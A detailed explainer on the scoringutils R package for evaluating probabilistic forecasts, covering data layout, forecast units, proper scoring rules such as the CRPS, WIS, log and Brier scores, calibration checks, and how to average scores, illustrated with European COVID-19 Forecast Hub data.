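# The scoringutils R package for evaluating forecasts

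## What scoringutils does and how to lay out the data

scoringutils is a free package for the programming language R that scores forecasts against what happened. The user supplies a table of predictions and outcomes. The package checks the table, computes scores for every forecast in it, and averages those scores by forecaster, place, date or any other column. It comes out of epidemiology, though nothing in the scoring depends on the subject being a disease.

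Nikos Bosse, of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), published the first version in June 2020 and still maintains the package. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) describes the package and the problem it addresses, which is how to compare several forecasters at once across times, places and kinds of target. Bosse wrote the paper with Hugo Gruson, Sebastian Funk and Sam Abbott, also of LSHTM; Anne Cori, of Imperial College London; and Edwin van Leeuwen, of both LSHTM and the UK Health Security Agency.

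This problem is common at forecast hubs, which collect forecasts from many teams in one format, combine them and evaluate them. The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly predictions of cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. Even the small extract that ships with scoringutils contains 887 forecasts from four models, covering four countries, two targets, eleven weekly rounds from 3 May to 12 July 2021, and horizons of one to three weeks. The extract is also incomplete, since UMass-MechBayes forecast only deaths and epiforecasts-EpiNow2 lacks nine of the death forecasts that the other models made. Bosse also made comparisons of this kind in a doctoral thesis (Bosse, 2024), which found that human forecasts of COVID-19 performed about as well as the hubs' combined models.

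### Forecasts and scoring rules

A point forecast is a single number, such as 500 deaths next week. It doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is, and hospital planners deciding how many beds they need may care more about the bad case than the middle one. A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution over the possible outcomes, usually as samples or quantiles. A sample forecast is a list of random draws from the distribution, which is what a simulation naturally produces. A quantile forecast gives the distribution's values at set probability levels. For example, a 5% quantile of 200 means a 5% chance of 200 or fewer deaths. The European hub uses 23 levels, from 1% to 99%.

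A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into one number, and by the usual convention lower is better. It is easy to pick a rule that rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and the score is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). Stating 70% then scores 0.42 on average, while stating 100% scores only 0.30. If the difference is squared, stating 100% still scores 0.30 on average, but stating 70% scores 0.21, which is the lowest average score the forecaster can get.

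The squared gap is a proper scoring rule: a score on which a forecaster cannot expect to do better than by reporting their true belief. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, give the formal version. Write S(F, y) for the score of a forecast distribution F when the outcome is y. The rule S is proper if, whenever the outcome Y really follows a distribution G, forecasting G has an expected score at least as good as forecasting any other F:

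E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)]

A scoring rule is strictly proper if only G reaches that minimum. Forecasters don't know G, but they minimise the score they expect by reporting what they believe. This holds only on average, so a forecaster who exaggerates can still beat an honest one in a single round by luck.

Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is not enough on its own, because a forecaster can get close to it by quoting the long-run average every time. A good forecast should also be sharp, meaning narrow, but Bosse (2025) points out in *Scoring rules in scoringutils* that a very precise forecast is no use if it is clearly wrong. The aim is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

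### What other R packages lacked

R already had plenty of code for scoring forecasts. The scoringRules package by Jordan and colleagues computes proper scoring rules for many distributions and for samples, and scoringutils relies on it for several sample scores. But scoringRules functions work on vectors and matrices, so a user with 887 forecasts in a table has to work out which numbers belong together, pass them to the functions, and then match each score to the right model and country. Jordan and colleagues also deliberately left out calibration checks to concentrate on comparing models.

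Some packages, such as fabletools, only score forecasts stored as objects of their own class. When Bosse and colleagues surveyed the field, the most similar package to scoringutils was yardstick, part of the tidymodels family of modelling packages. It works on tables of forecasts from any source and lets users add their own scores, but it then dealt mainly with point forecasts and classification. They describe scoringutils as the first package with extensive support for quantile forecasts, the format used by several disease forecasting hubs.

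That gap has since narrowed. Posit (2026) announced that yardstick 1.4.0 includes the weighted interval score, the standard score for quantile forecasts, and the ranked probability score for ordered categories. The announcement's example tunes a single neural network on house prices, and an analyst doing similar work may not need scoringutils. For forecasts from a dozen teams, with some missing, scoringutils still looks like the better fit because it was built to compare forecasters.

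### Two versions of the paper, fourteen of the package

The paper has two different versions with the same title. The 2022 version is mostly a guide to the metrics, with long tables of formulas and caveats. The revision of 1 November 2024 focuses on the workflow of validating the data, scoring the forecasts and summarising the scores. It appeared a day after version 2.0.0 of the package, a rewrite that broke existing code.

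Among other changes, the rewrite renamed the columns. According to the changelog on R-universe, a site that builds and hosts R packages, `true_value` became `observed`, `prediction` became `predicted`, `quantile` became `quantile_level` and `sample` became `sample_id`. Anyone who runs code from the 2022 paper in a current installation will therefore get errors at the first step. The up-to-date guide to the metrics is by Bosse and comes with the package.

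The newest release is 2.3.0, of 27 September 2026, the fourteenth in six years according to R Observatory's *scoringutils* page. Some of the recent work is partly machine-written. Since February 2026, at least 71 of the project's 2,962 recorded changes credit Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. *Utilities for Scoring and Assessing Predictions* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) lists Bosse, Abbott, Gruson and Funk as the software's authors and four other people as contributors, a slight change from the paper's author list.

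### One row per quantile or draw

Every input table needs a column `observed` for the outcome and a column `predicted` for the forecast. Quantile forecasts also need `quantile_level`, and sample forecasts need `sample_id`. Each row holds one quantile or one draw, so a single forecast takes up many rows. These four come from the European example data:

| model | location | target_type | forecast_date | target_end_date | quantile_level | predicted | observed |
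|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroCOVIDhub-ensemble | DE | Cases | 2021-05-03 | 2021-05-15 | 0.010 | 63106 | 64985 |
| EuroCOVIDhub-ensemble | DE | Cases | 2021-05-03 | 2021-05-15 | 0.025 | 67867 | 64985 |
| epiforecasts-EpiNow2 | IT | Deaths | 2021-07-12 | 2021-07-24 | 0.975 | 611 | 78 |
| epiforecasts-EpiNow2 | IT | Deaths | 2021-07-12 | 2021-07-24 | 0.990 | 719 | 78 |

Every row of a forecast repeats the observed outcome. In the first two rows, the outcome is 64,985 cases in Germany. This lies between the ensemble's 1% and 2.5% quantiles, so the forecast gave a count that low less than a 2.5% chance.

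The quantile table has 20,545 rows, with 23 for each of the 887 forecasts and another 144 that contain an outcome but no prediction. The sample version of the same data has 40 draws per forecast and 35,624 rows in total.

The user then converts the table into a forecast object, a table that scoringutils has checked and labelled with its forecast type. For quantile forecasts the function is `as_forecast_quantile()`:

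```r
fc <- as_forecast_quantile(
  example_quantile,
  forecast_unit = c("model", "location", "target_type",
                    "forecast_date", "target_end_date", "horizon")
)
```

If the columns have other names, you can rename them on input with further arguments. Printing `fc` shows the forecast type and the columns that identify each forecast, both worth checking every time before calling `score()`.

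Each forecast type has its own converter, whose name ends with the name of the type. Version 2.0.0 had five types. Version 2.1.0 added ordinal forecasts in March 2025, and version 2.2.0 added the multivariate types in April 2026.

| Type | What one forecast consists of | What it needs besides `observed` and `predicted` |
|---|---|---|
| point | a single number | nothing |
| binary | the probability of one of two outcomes | nothing, but `observed` must be a factor (R's type for categories) with two levels |
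| nominal | a probability for each of several unordered classes | `predicted_label` |
| ordinal | a probability for each of several ordered classes, such as low, medium and high | `predicted_label` |
| quantile | values at set probability levels | `quantile_level` |
| sample | random draws | `sample_id` |
| multivariate sample | random draws for several quantities together | `sample_id` and the argument `joint_across` |
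| multivariate point | one number for each of several quantities together | the argument `joint_across` |

The argument `joint_across` names the columns over which the forecast is joint, for example `location`. Unlike separate forecasts for each country, joint draws can represent that bad weeks in Germany and Italy tend to coincide.

`as_forecast_quantile()` also accepts a sample forecast and estimates the quantiles from the draws. The package has no forecast type for a distribution given as a formula, such as a normal distribution with a given mean and standard deviation, so a forecaster must first draw samples from it or calculate its quantiles.

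### The forecast unit

One forecast spans many rows, so the package has to identify which rows belong together. It treats rows as one forecast if they have the same values in every column other than required ones such as `predicted` and `quantile_level`. This combination of columns is the forecast unit. In the example data, it consists of the six columns in the code above plus `location_name`, which doesn't affect the grouping because it only repeats `location` in words.

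The rule fails if a column is missing. Without `target_type`, the ensemble's forecasts of German cases and German deaths for the same week have the same unit. The merged forecast has two values at each quantile level, but scoringutils allows only one. The conversion stops with an error about duplicates, and `get_duplicate_forecasts()` lists the rows involved.

An extra column is harder to notice. Bosse and colleagues give the example of a column `even` that is 1 on even-numbered rows and 0 on odd ones. If the quantiles are in order, this column splits each forecast of 23 levels into one piece with 12 levels and another with 11. The hub's levels are symmetric around the median, so each piece still forms complete prediction intervals and can be scored, but neither score is correct for the full forecast. The example is contrived, but a leftover column of row numbers causes a bigger problem because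 it turns every row into a separate forecast.

Unneeded columns can also cause `score()` to drop forecasts. Since version 2.0.0, it drops any row with a missing value in any column, according to the changelog on R-universe. This is harmless in the example data, where it removes the 144 rows without a prediction, but if the data had a mostly empty comments column, `score()` would drop most of the forecasts.

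The `forecast_unit` argument solves the problem of surplus columns by removing every column that is neither part of the unit nor required. It doesn't help with a missing column, and a user who forgets to list `target_type` there creates the duplicates described above. Still, specifying the unit is safer than letting the package infer it, if only because the next reader of the code can check it.

### Input errors that used to pass silently

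Until version 2.3.0, several input mistakes produced wrong scores without an error. The easiest one to make is reversing the factor levels in yes/no forecasts. According to the help page for *as_forecast_binary*, `predicted` is the probability of the highest level of the factor `observed`, which is the second of its two levels. R puts 0 before 1 and FALSE before TRUE by default, so this is normally the probability that the event happens. If someone has manually set the levels to 1 and then 0, a 90% forecast that the event will happen is scored as a 90% forecast that it won't. If the event then happens, the squared difference between forecast and outcome is 0.81 instead of 0.01. The package now warns about reversed levels but still computes the score, so the mistake can go unnoticed in a script that suppresses warnings.

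R Observatory's copy of the release notes shows that other faults now stop the run. One occurs when a user renames a column of probabilities from `prob` to `predicted` in a table that already has a `predicted` column. Previously, the resulting table had two columns named `predicted`, passed validation, and was scored using the wrong one.

The duplicate check also had a gap. It looks for repeated quantile levels or draw numbers within a forecast, so it catches a missing `target_type` column in the hub data, where cases and deaths share the same 23 quantile levels. But if the draws for cases were numbered 1 to 40 and those for deaths 41 to 80, nothing repeated and the check missed the error. Cases and deaths were then merged into one forecast with two different observed values, and `score()` returned several wrong rows for it. Version 2.3.0 rejects any forecast unit with conflicting values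 in `observed`.

Before version 2.3.0, converting samples to quantiles could also return wrong quantiles without warning if the requested levels were not symmetric around the median, such as 10% and 20% alone. Version 2.3.0 computes exactly the levels requested. These problems give no reason to doubt evaluations with clean input, but an older analysis that set factor levels by hand, renamed columns or converted samples to asymmetric quantile levels is worth rerunning.

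## Choosing and computing a score

The function `score()` takes a forecast object and returns a table with one row per forecast and one column per score. The forecast type limits which scores can be used. For instance, a log score needs a probability density, which 23 quantiles don't provide. By default, `score()` applies a list of scores chosen for the forecast type, which `get_metrics(fc)` displays for a forecast object `fc`.

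| Type | Main default scores | Other default columns |
|---|---|---|
| point | absolute error, squared error, absolute percentage error | none |
| sample | continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), log score, Dawid-Sebastiani score | components of the CRPS, bias, median absolute deviation, errors of the median and the mean |
| quantile | weighted interval score (WIS) | components of the WIS, bias, coverage of the 50% and 90% intervals, error of the median |
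| binary | Brier score, log score | none |

### Point forecasts

The absolute error is |y − ŷ| and the squared error is (y − ŷ)², where ŷ is the forecast and y the outcome. Raising a forecast by a small step increases the absolute error by that step for every outcome below the forecast and reduces it by the same step for every outcome above. This lowers the expected absolute error as long as more than half of the probability lies above the forecast, so the best forecast under absolute error is the median. Squared error falls more when the forecast moves towards a distant outcome than towards a near one, and the best forecast is the mean.

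A score that doesn't match the task can favor the worse forecaster. Bosse simulated 1,000 outcomes by squaring draws from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 4. One forecaster always states the average of the outcomes. The other subtracts a random amount from that average, 10 on average, and so is worse at forecasting the mean. Yet the worse forecaster has the lower absolute error, 32.5 against 34.5. Squared error ranks the two correctly, with 2,290 for the worse forecaster and 2,171 for the better one. The squared draws have a long upper tail, so their mean (about 41) is well above their median (about 26), and subtracting about 10 brings the forecast closer to the median.

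`score()` reports both errors for every point forecast, but nothing in the data shows whether the forecaster meant the mean or the median. Whoever collects the forecasts should ask for one or the other in advance.

The absolute percentage error, |y − ŷ| / |y|, is harder to match to a task because it favours low forecasts. For counts, the error is at most 100% when the forecast is too low but has no upper limit when it is too high. If 50, 100 and 200 cases are equally likely, the expected error is 50% for a forecast of 100 and 42% for a forecast of 50. The forecast with the lowest expected error is the median of a distribution whose density is proportional to f(y)/y, where f is the forecaster's own density, and few forecasters would report that median without being told to.

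### Sample forecasts: the CRPS

The CRPS extends the absolute error to a whole distribution:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, and 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if the observed outcome y is at most x and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the squared errors of these probabilities over all thresholds x.

For m draws x₁, …, xₘ, the formula in Jordan and colleagues needs only distances:

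CRPS = (1/m) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

For a forecast with draws of 90, 100 and 110 and an outcome of 120, the distances to the outcome are 30, 20 and 10, with a mean of 20. The distances between draws, counting each pair in both directions, add up to 80, and dividing by 2 × 3² = 18 gives 4.44. The CRPS is 20 − 4.44 = 15.56, in the units of the data. If all three draws were 100, the distances between them would be zero and the CRPS would equal the absolute error of 20.

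The second term gives forecasters a reason to report their uncertainty honestly, because with the first term alone they would do best by putting every draw at the median. In the appendix to their 2022 paper, Bosse and colleagues print the two terms with their signs reversed. That formula would give −15.56 here and, since smaller values are better, would rank forecasters in reverse order.

`score()` also splits the CRPS into dispersion, overprediction and underprediction. Dispersion is the CRPS the forecast would have received if the outcome had equalled the forecast's median. With a median of 100, this is 6.67 − 4.44 = 2.22. The remaining 13.33 is underprediction, because the outcome lies above the median.

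The number of draws slightly affects the score. The double sum includes each draw's zero distance to itself, so it understates the spread and makes the CRPS slightly too high. For a perfect forecaster with m draws, the excess averages 1/m of the true score, which is 2.5% with the 40 draws of the example data and 0.1% with 1,000. A small difference in CRPS between models with very different numbers of draws may therefore be partly due to this excess.

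### The log score and the Dawid-Sebastiani score

The log score is −log f(y), the negative natural logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome. The Dawid-Sebastiani score uses only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the forecast:

DSS(F, y) = ((y − μ)/σ)² + 2 log σ

For a normal forecast with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the three scores are:

| Outcome | CRPS | Log score | Dawid-Sebastiani score |
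|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 160 | 48.7 | 8.4 | 15.0 |
| 220 | 108.7 | 21.9 | 42.0 |

Moving the outcome from 160 to 220 adds 60 to the CRPS, the same as the extra distance. The log score rises by 4.5 over the first 60 units and by 13.5 over the next 60, because the log density of a normal distribution falls with the square of the distance from the mean.

Choosing between the CRPS and the log score can change which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose the outcome is 100 in nine weeks and 220 in the tenth, and two forecasters always issue normal forecasts with mean 100, one with a standard deviation of 20 and the other with 40. The narrower forecasts have the better average CRPS (15.1 against 18.2), but the tenth week alone gives the wider forecasts the better average log score (5.1 against 5.7).

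For normal forecasts, the Dawid-Sebastiani score is twice the log score minus a constant, so the two scores rank forecasts identically. For other shapes, two forecasts with the same mean and standard deviation get the same Dawid-Sebastiani score, even if one has two separate peaks. Bosse and colleagues saw little advantage in it beyond being easy to compute.

The log score is local, meaning it depends only on the density at the outcome, while the CRPS is global and depends on the whole distribution. Bosse and colleagues illustrate this with a football match that ends with two goals. Two forecasters gave two goals a probability of 0.35, so both get a log score of 1.05, but one of them put much of the remaining probability on goal counts far from two and gets a worse CRPS. That seems right if someone has to act on the forecast, since being nearly correct usually has some value. The case for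 local scores comes from statistical inference, where the question is how probable a model made the observed data. Bosse notes that the log score also has the advantage of ranking forecasters the same way whether they forecast deaths or the logarithm of deaths.

The log score also has a practical problem. Draws have no density, so the software must estimate one by placing a normal curve on each draw and averaging the curves. If the outcome falls in the tail, the score depends heavily on the width of those curves. For the draws 90, 100 and 110 and the outcome 120, the default rule gives a width of about 6.3 and the log score is 5.1. Halving the width raises the score to 8.1, although the forecast is the same. The default CRPS calculation has no such setting.

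Three draws is an extreme case, and the problem shrinks with more draws. When Jordan and colleagues forecast US economic growth for the four quarters of 2014 with 20,000 draws, the log scores from smoothed draws differed by at most 0.04 from those computed with the model's own normal distributions. But more draws don't solve the problem for counts, because smoothing gives probability to impossible values such as 3.5 deaths. Bosse advises against using the log score for discrete forecasts. The CRPS is the safer default for a typical epidemic simulation, which has a few hundred whole-number draws.

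### Quantile forecasts: the weighted interval score

Hub forecasts consist of quantiles, so neither formula for the CRPS applies directly. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to score them as a set of prediction intervals. The 5% and 95% quantiles, for example, form the 90% interval. For an interval from l to u that leaves a probability of α outside, the interval score is:

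IS = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y < l, or + (2/α)(y − u) if y > u

If the outcome falls inside the interval, the score is the interval's width. The factor 2/α, which is 20 for a 90% interval and 4 for a 50% interval, makes the score proper. Raising the upper bound u by one unit adds 1 to the width and reduces the penalty by 2/α whenever the outcome lies above u. These effects balance when the probability of an outcome above u is α/2, which is when u is the 1 − α/2 quantile the forecaster actually believes.

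The WIS combines K intervals with the median m:

WIS = (1/(K + ½)) × (½ |y − m| + Σₖ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ)

Consider a forecast with a median of 100, a 50% interval from 80 to 120 and a 90% interval from 60 to 150. The outcome is 160.

| Part of the forecast | Score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| median | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| 50% interval | 40 + 4 × 40 = 200 | 0.25 | 50 |
| 90% interval | 90 + 20 × 10 = 290 | 0.05 | 14.5 |

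The weighted scores add up to 94.5, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 37.8. The dispersion, which comes from the interval widths, is (0.25 × 40 + 0.05 × 90)/2.5 = 5.8. The other 32 is underprediction, including the error of the median.

Scoring each quantile separately gives the same number. The quantile score, or pinball loss, for a quantile q at level τ is 2(1 − τ)(q − y) if the outcome y is at or below q, and 2τ(y − q) if it is above. (Bosse's guide omits the brackets around q − y in the first formula.) The quantiles at 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% score 10, 40, 60, 60 and 19, and the mean of these scores is 37.8. The two methods always agree because an interval's weighted score is half the sum of the quantile scores at its two ends.

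`wis()` returns this mean by default. According to the help page *Weighted interval score (WIS)*, setting `count_median_twice = TRUE` gives the median the weight of a full interval. This raises the score in the example to 41.5. The choice matters less with 23 quantiles, but scores from the two settings still shouldn't be compared with each other.

As the number of evenly spaced quantiles grows, the WIS approaches the CRPS. The hub's 23 levels aren't quite evenly spaced because they include 1%, 2.5%, 97.5% and 99%, so wide intervals get slightly more weight than in the CRPS. Two distributions that agree at all 23 levels get the same WIS, even if they differ between or beyond those levels, so Bosse's description of the WIS as strictly proper is true only of the quantiles themselves.

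#### Reading the components

The components help to explain a difference in scores. In the 2022 paper, Bosse and colleagues report these averages for the example forecasts of COVID-19 cases:

| Model | WIS | Dispersion | Underprediction | Overprediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroCOVIDhub-baseline | 28,484 | 4,103 | 10,285 | 14,096 |
| EuroCOVIDhub-ensemble | 17,944 | 3,664 | 4,237 | 10,043 |
| epiforecasts-EpiNow2 | 20,832 | 5,664 | 3,260 | 11,907 |

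The ensemble beats the baseline by 10,540, of which only 439 comes from narrower forecasts and the rest from smaller misses. EpiNow2 has less underprediction than the ensemble, but its forecasts are wider and it has more overprediction. A large overprediction value doesn't prove that a model's forecasts are systematically too high, since a few big misses can produce it and even a well-calibrated forecaster can have unequal overprediction and underprediction.

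An outcome below an interval means the forecast was too high, which is overprediction. The help page for `wis()` wrongly calls this underprediction, although its formula is correct. The reference manual for version 2.1.2 by Bosse and colleagues contains the same swap in its description of the CRPS components.

#### When the WIS and the log score disagree

Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. Both are far too low: forecast F has mean 60 and standard deviation 31, and forecast G has mean 80 and standard deviation 26.8. F has a slightly better (lower) log score, 9.37 against 9.69, because its wider distribution gives 190 a slightly higher probability. G has the better WIS, 88.9 against 105.3, because its quantiles are mostly closer to 190. These WIS values come from *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022); the original article gave 87.8 for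 G and 103.9 for F.

Suppose the count is the number of hospital beds needed. Bracher and colleagues suggest that G was the more useful forecast, since a planner preparing for its 95% quantile would have had 128 beds ready, compared with 118 under F. Bosse and colleagues also used hospital beds as an example in 2022, but they argued for the log score, reasoning that planners may prefer too much caution to too much confidence. The better choice of score depends on how the planner uses the forecast. Someone who uses only the 95% quantile gains nothing from F's slightly higher probability of exactly 190. But Bracher and colleagues accept that the log score may be more appropriate if a single badly wrong forecast would be disastrous.

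### Yes/no forecasts

The Brier score, the squared difference from the earlier rain example, is (1 − p)² if an event with forecast probability p happens and p² if it doesn't. Bosse swaps these two cases in the text of the April 2026 guide, but the guide's simulation results fit the correct formula. The log score is −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't.

In that simulation, an event has a true probability of 70% and occurs or fails to occur a million times. Bosse compares an overconfident forecast of 85% and an underconfident one of 55% with the correct forecast:

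| Forecast | Increase in Brier score | Increase in log score |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (overconfident) | 0.0224 | 0.0717 |
| 55% (underconfident) | 0.0226 | 0.0474 |

The Brier score penalizes the two errors equally. If the true probability is q, stating p instead of q raises the expected score by (p − q)², which is 0.0225 in both cases, and the small difference in the table is due to chance. The log score penalizes overconfidence about 50% more than underconfidence.

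The gap between the Brier and log scores widens near certainty. If an event fails to happen, raising its forecast from 99% to 99.9% increases the Brier score only from 0.980 to 0.998, but increases the log score from 4.6 to 6.9. A forecast of 100% gets an infinite log score, and the forecaster's average then stays infinite. The log score therefore suits questions where the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 matters, provided that forecasters know in advance not to state 0% or 100%.

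### Several categories or several quantities

With more than two categories, the log score still depends only on the probability given to the category that occurred. If the categories are ordered, the ranked probability score also accounts for how far the other probabilities were from that category. It sums the squared errors of the cumulative probabilities, which makes it a discrete version of the CRPS. Suppose the outcome is "high" and two forecasters each gave it 40%. The first put 50% on "medium" and 10% on "low", while the second put 10% on "medium" and 50% on "low". Their log scores are equal, but the first has a ranked probability score of 0.37 and the second 0.61.

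For joint forecasts of several quantities, the energy score applies the CRPS formula for draws to whole vectors, using straight-line distance in place of the absolute difference. The variogram score compares the observed differences between pairs of quantities, such as deaths in Germany and Italy, with the differences the forecast implied. It is better than the energy score for checking whether a model has the correlations right.

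### Using your own scores

Users can shorten the default list or add functions of their own. A hospital that plans for the 95% quantile might want to score that quantile alone:

```r
q95 <- function(observed, predicted, quantile_level) {
  q <- predicted[, abs(quantile_level - 0.95) < 1e-9]
  2 * ifelse(observed <= q, 0.05, 0.95) * abs(observed - q)
}

score(fc, metrics = c(get_metrics(fc, select = "wis"),
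                      list(q95 = q95)))
```

For the bed forecasts above, this score is 136.8 for F and 117.8 for G.

`score()` passes each scoring function the outcomes first, the predictions second and, for quantile forecasts, the quantile levels third. Bosse and colleagues explain in the revised paper that it matches these arguments by position, so functions from other packages work even if their arguments have different names. Sample and quantile predictions are passed as a matrix with one row per forecast. Each function's name in the list of metrics becomes the name of its column in the output.

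The revised paper also says that users can pass extra settings to a score through `score()` itself, but the later reference manual by Bosse and colleagues says to fix them in the function beforehand, for example with `purrr::partial(wis, count_median_twice = TRUE)`. The manual also says that `score()` catches errors in individual scores. A faulty function therefore may not stop the run, so it's worth checking that the output contains every expected column.

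For quantiles that don't form symmetric pairs, such as 50%, 80% and 95%, `wis()` stops with an error by default. The function `quantile_score()` accepts them but doesn't split the score into dispersion, overprediction and underprediction.

This process does not test whether a new score is proper, and changes that look sensible can make a score improper. Bracher and colleagues describe two such changes in FluSight, the influenza forecasting challenge of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The organisers cut off the log score at a fixed limit to avoid infinite penalties, which made it improper. Until the 2018/2019 season, they also used a version that gave credit for probability in categories close to the outcome. If a forecaster thinks that categories 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely and the score counts neighbouring categories as correct, an honest forecast gets an average score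 of 0.27, while putting 100% on category 2 guarantees the best possible score, 0.

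## Checking calibration and comparing forecasters

An average score ranks forecasters, but it doesn't show whether a model's forecasts are too high, too low, too narrow or too wide. It can also mislead when the forecasters answered different questions.

### Bias

For a sample forecast, bias is 1 − 2F(y), where F(y) is the share of draws below the outcome y, with draws equal to y counting half. If 80% of the draws lie below the outcome, the forecast was mostly too low and its bias is −0.6.

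For counts, bias is 1 − (P(y) + P(y − 1)), where y is the observed count and P(y) is the forecast probability of y or fewer. The April 2026 guide by Bosse has P(y + 1) instead of P(y − 1), which would give a bias of −1 to a forecast whose draws all equal y. According to the release notes for scoringutils 2.3.0, the error was only in the documentation.

For a quantile forecast, bias is 1 minus twice a quantile level that depends on the outcome. If the outcome is above the median, the function uses the lowest level whose quantile is at least as high as the outcome. If the outcome is below the median, it uses the highest level whose quantile is no higher than the outcome.

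Suppose a forecast has a median of 100, a 75% quantile of 120 and a 95% quantile of 150, with no higher quantiles. If the outcome is 130, the bias is 1 − 2 × 0.95 = −0.9. An outcome of 160 is above every quantile, so the function uses a level of 100% and the bias is −1, even though the forecast gave a 5% chance of a value above 150.

This rule rounds the bias away from zero. The forecast put between 75% and 95% of its probability below 130, so the exact bias could be anything from −0.5 to −0.9. With the hub's 23 quantile levels, rounding changes the bias by at most 0.1, but bias values from models with very different sets of quantiles aren't comparable.

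Bosse and colleagues simulated forecasts that were half a standard deviation too high, with an average bias of 0.27. Bias doesn't measure the size of a miss. Across all its forecasts in the example data, the hub ensemble has an average bias of 0.008, yet its overprediction is more than twice its underprediction (5,025 against 2,121). Its forecasts leaned high about as much as low, but its largest misses were overpredictions.

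### Coverage

Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a prediction interval. A calibrated forecaster's 50% intervals contain about half of the outcomes, and their 90% intervals contain about nine in ten. Intervals with lower coverage are too narrow, or overconfident, and those with higher coverage are too wide. `get_coverage()` returns these shares and their differences from the stated levels.

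It also returns quantile coverage, the share of outcomes below each quantile, which can reveal a bias that interval coverage does not show. In two-week-ahead forecasts, the hub baseline's 10% intervals contained 9% of outcomes, close to the target, but 68% of outcomes were below its medians, so its forecasts tended to be too high.

Pooling different targets can hide errors too. The results in scoringutils' *Handling missing forecasts*, a guide that comes with the package, make it possible to separate cases from deaths on the 247 targets that EpiNow2 forecast:

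| Ensemble intervals | Cases (128) | Deaths (119) | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39% | 87% | 62% |
| 90% | 80% | 100% | 90% |

The ensemble's 90% intervals were too narrow for cases and too wide for deaths, although their coverage looks perfect when the two are combined. It's therefore safer to call `get_coverage()` with `by = c("model", "target_type")` than with `by = "model"` alone.

Coverage is not a sound basis for ranking forecasters because it is easy to game. A forecaster can get 90% coverage with useless forecasts by giving an extremely wide interval nine times out of ten and one that is far off the tenth time.

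### The probability integral transform histogram

The probability integral transform (PIT) of an outcome y is u = F(y), the forecast probability of a value up to y. If the forecasts are calibrated, 30% of outcomes fall below the 30% quantile of their forecasts, so 30% of the u values are below 0.3. The same holds at every other level, so a histogram of the u values is flat.

The 2024 paper by Bosse and colleagues illustrates the other shapes with outcomes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a very large number of outcomes, the histograms would look like this:

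| Forecast | u below 0.1 | u from 0.4 to 0.6 | u above 0.9 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 10% | 20% | 10% | flat |
| standard deviation 0.5 (too narrow) | 26% | 10% | 26% | U |
| standard deviation 2 (too wide) | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | hump |
| mean 0.5 (too high) | 22% | 18% | 4% | triangle, high on the left |

If the forecasts are too low, the triangle is high on the right.

A flat histogram doesn't prove calibration, because opposite errors can cancel. Suppose a model forecasts too high in summer and too low in winter, and the summer histogram falls in a straight line from left to right while the winter histogram is its mirror image. The histogram for the whole year is then exactly flat, although the model is wrong in both seasons. Separate histograms for each season would show the problem, but only if someone thinks to split the data that way.

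Statistical tests of flatness assume independent outcomes, but forecast errors for neighbouring weeks or countries tend to be correlated. In 2022 Bosse and colleagues advised against such tests in most applied work. In the later paper, they add that, in their experience, the Anderson-Darling test rejects flatness too readily.

`get_pit_histogram()` draws ten bins for sample forecasts and one per available quantile for quantile forecasts. With counts, F jumps at each whole number, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't give evenly spread u values. The function corrects for this by default. According to the changelog on R-universe, it wrongly treated continuous data as counts until version 2.1.1 (June 2025). Histograms of continuous forecasts made with earlier 2.x versions should be redrawn.

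### Averaging scores

`summarise_scores()` combines scores across the columns the user doesn't list in `by`. It takes the mean by default but accepts other functions, such as the median, which looks attractive because one very bad week can't dominate it.

However, the median of proper scores usually isn't proper. The forecaster in the earlier rain example believes the chance of rain is 70% every day. If that is right, it rains on about 70% of days, so the median Brier score is the score for a rainy day, (1 − p)². Stating 70% gives a median of 0.09, while stating 100% gives a better median of 0. The mean score is still better for the honest forecast, at 0.21 against 0.30.

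Means have another problem when targets differ in size, because the larger target dominates the average. Two weeks ahead, the ensemble's mean WIS is about 17,000 for cases and 41 for deaths. With equal numbers of each, the overall average is about 8,520. If the death forecasts became ten times worse, the average would rise by only 2%. Averaging over horizons has a similar effect, since forecasts further ahead have larger errors and dominate the result.

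Even a perfect forecaster would score far worse on case counts than on death counts, because cases vary by thousands and deaths by dozens. A perfect normal forecast with standard deviation σ has an expected CRPS of σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. The simplest remedy is to report scores separately for each target type and horizon.

### Scoring on the log scale

Countries also differ in size, and a separate table for each of 32 countries is hard to read. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, suggest taking the logarithm of both forecasts and outcomes before computing the CRPS or WIS. For a point forecast ŷ and an outcome y, the absolute error becomes |log(ŷ/y)|, which depends only on the ratio of forecast to outcome. Forecasting 200 or 50 when the outcome is 100 gives the same error, 0.69.

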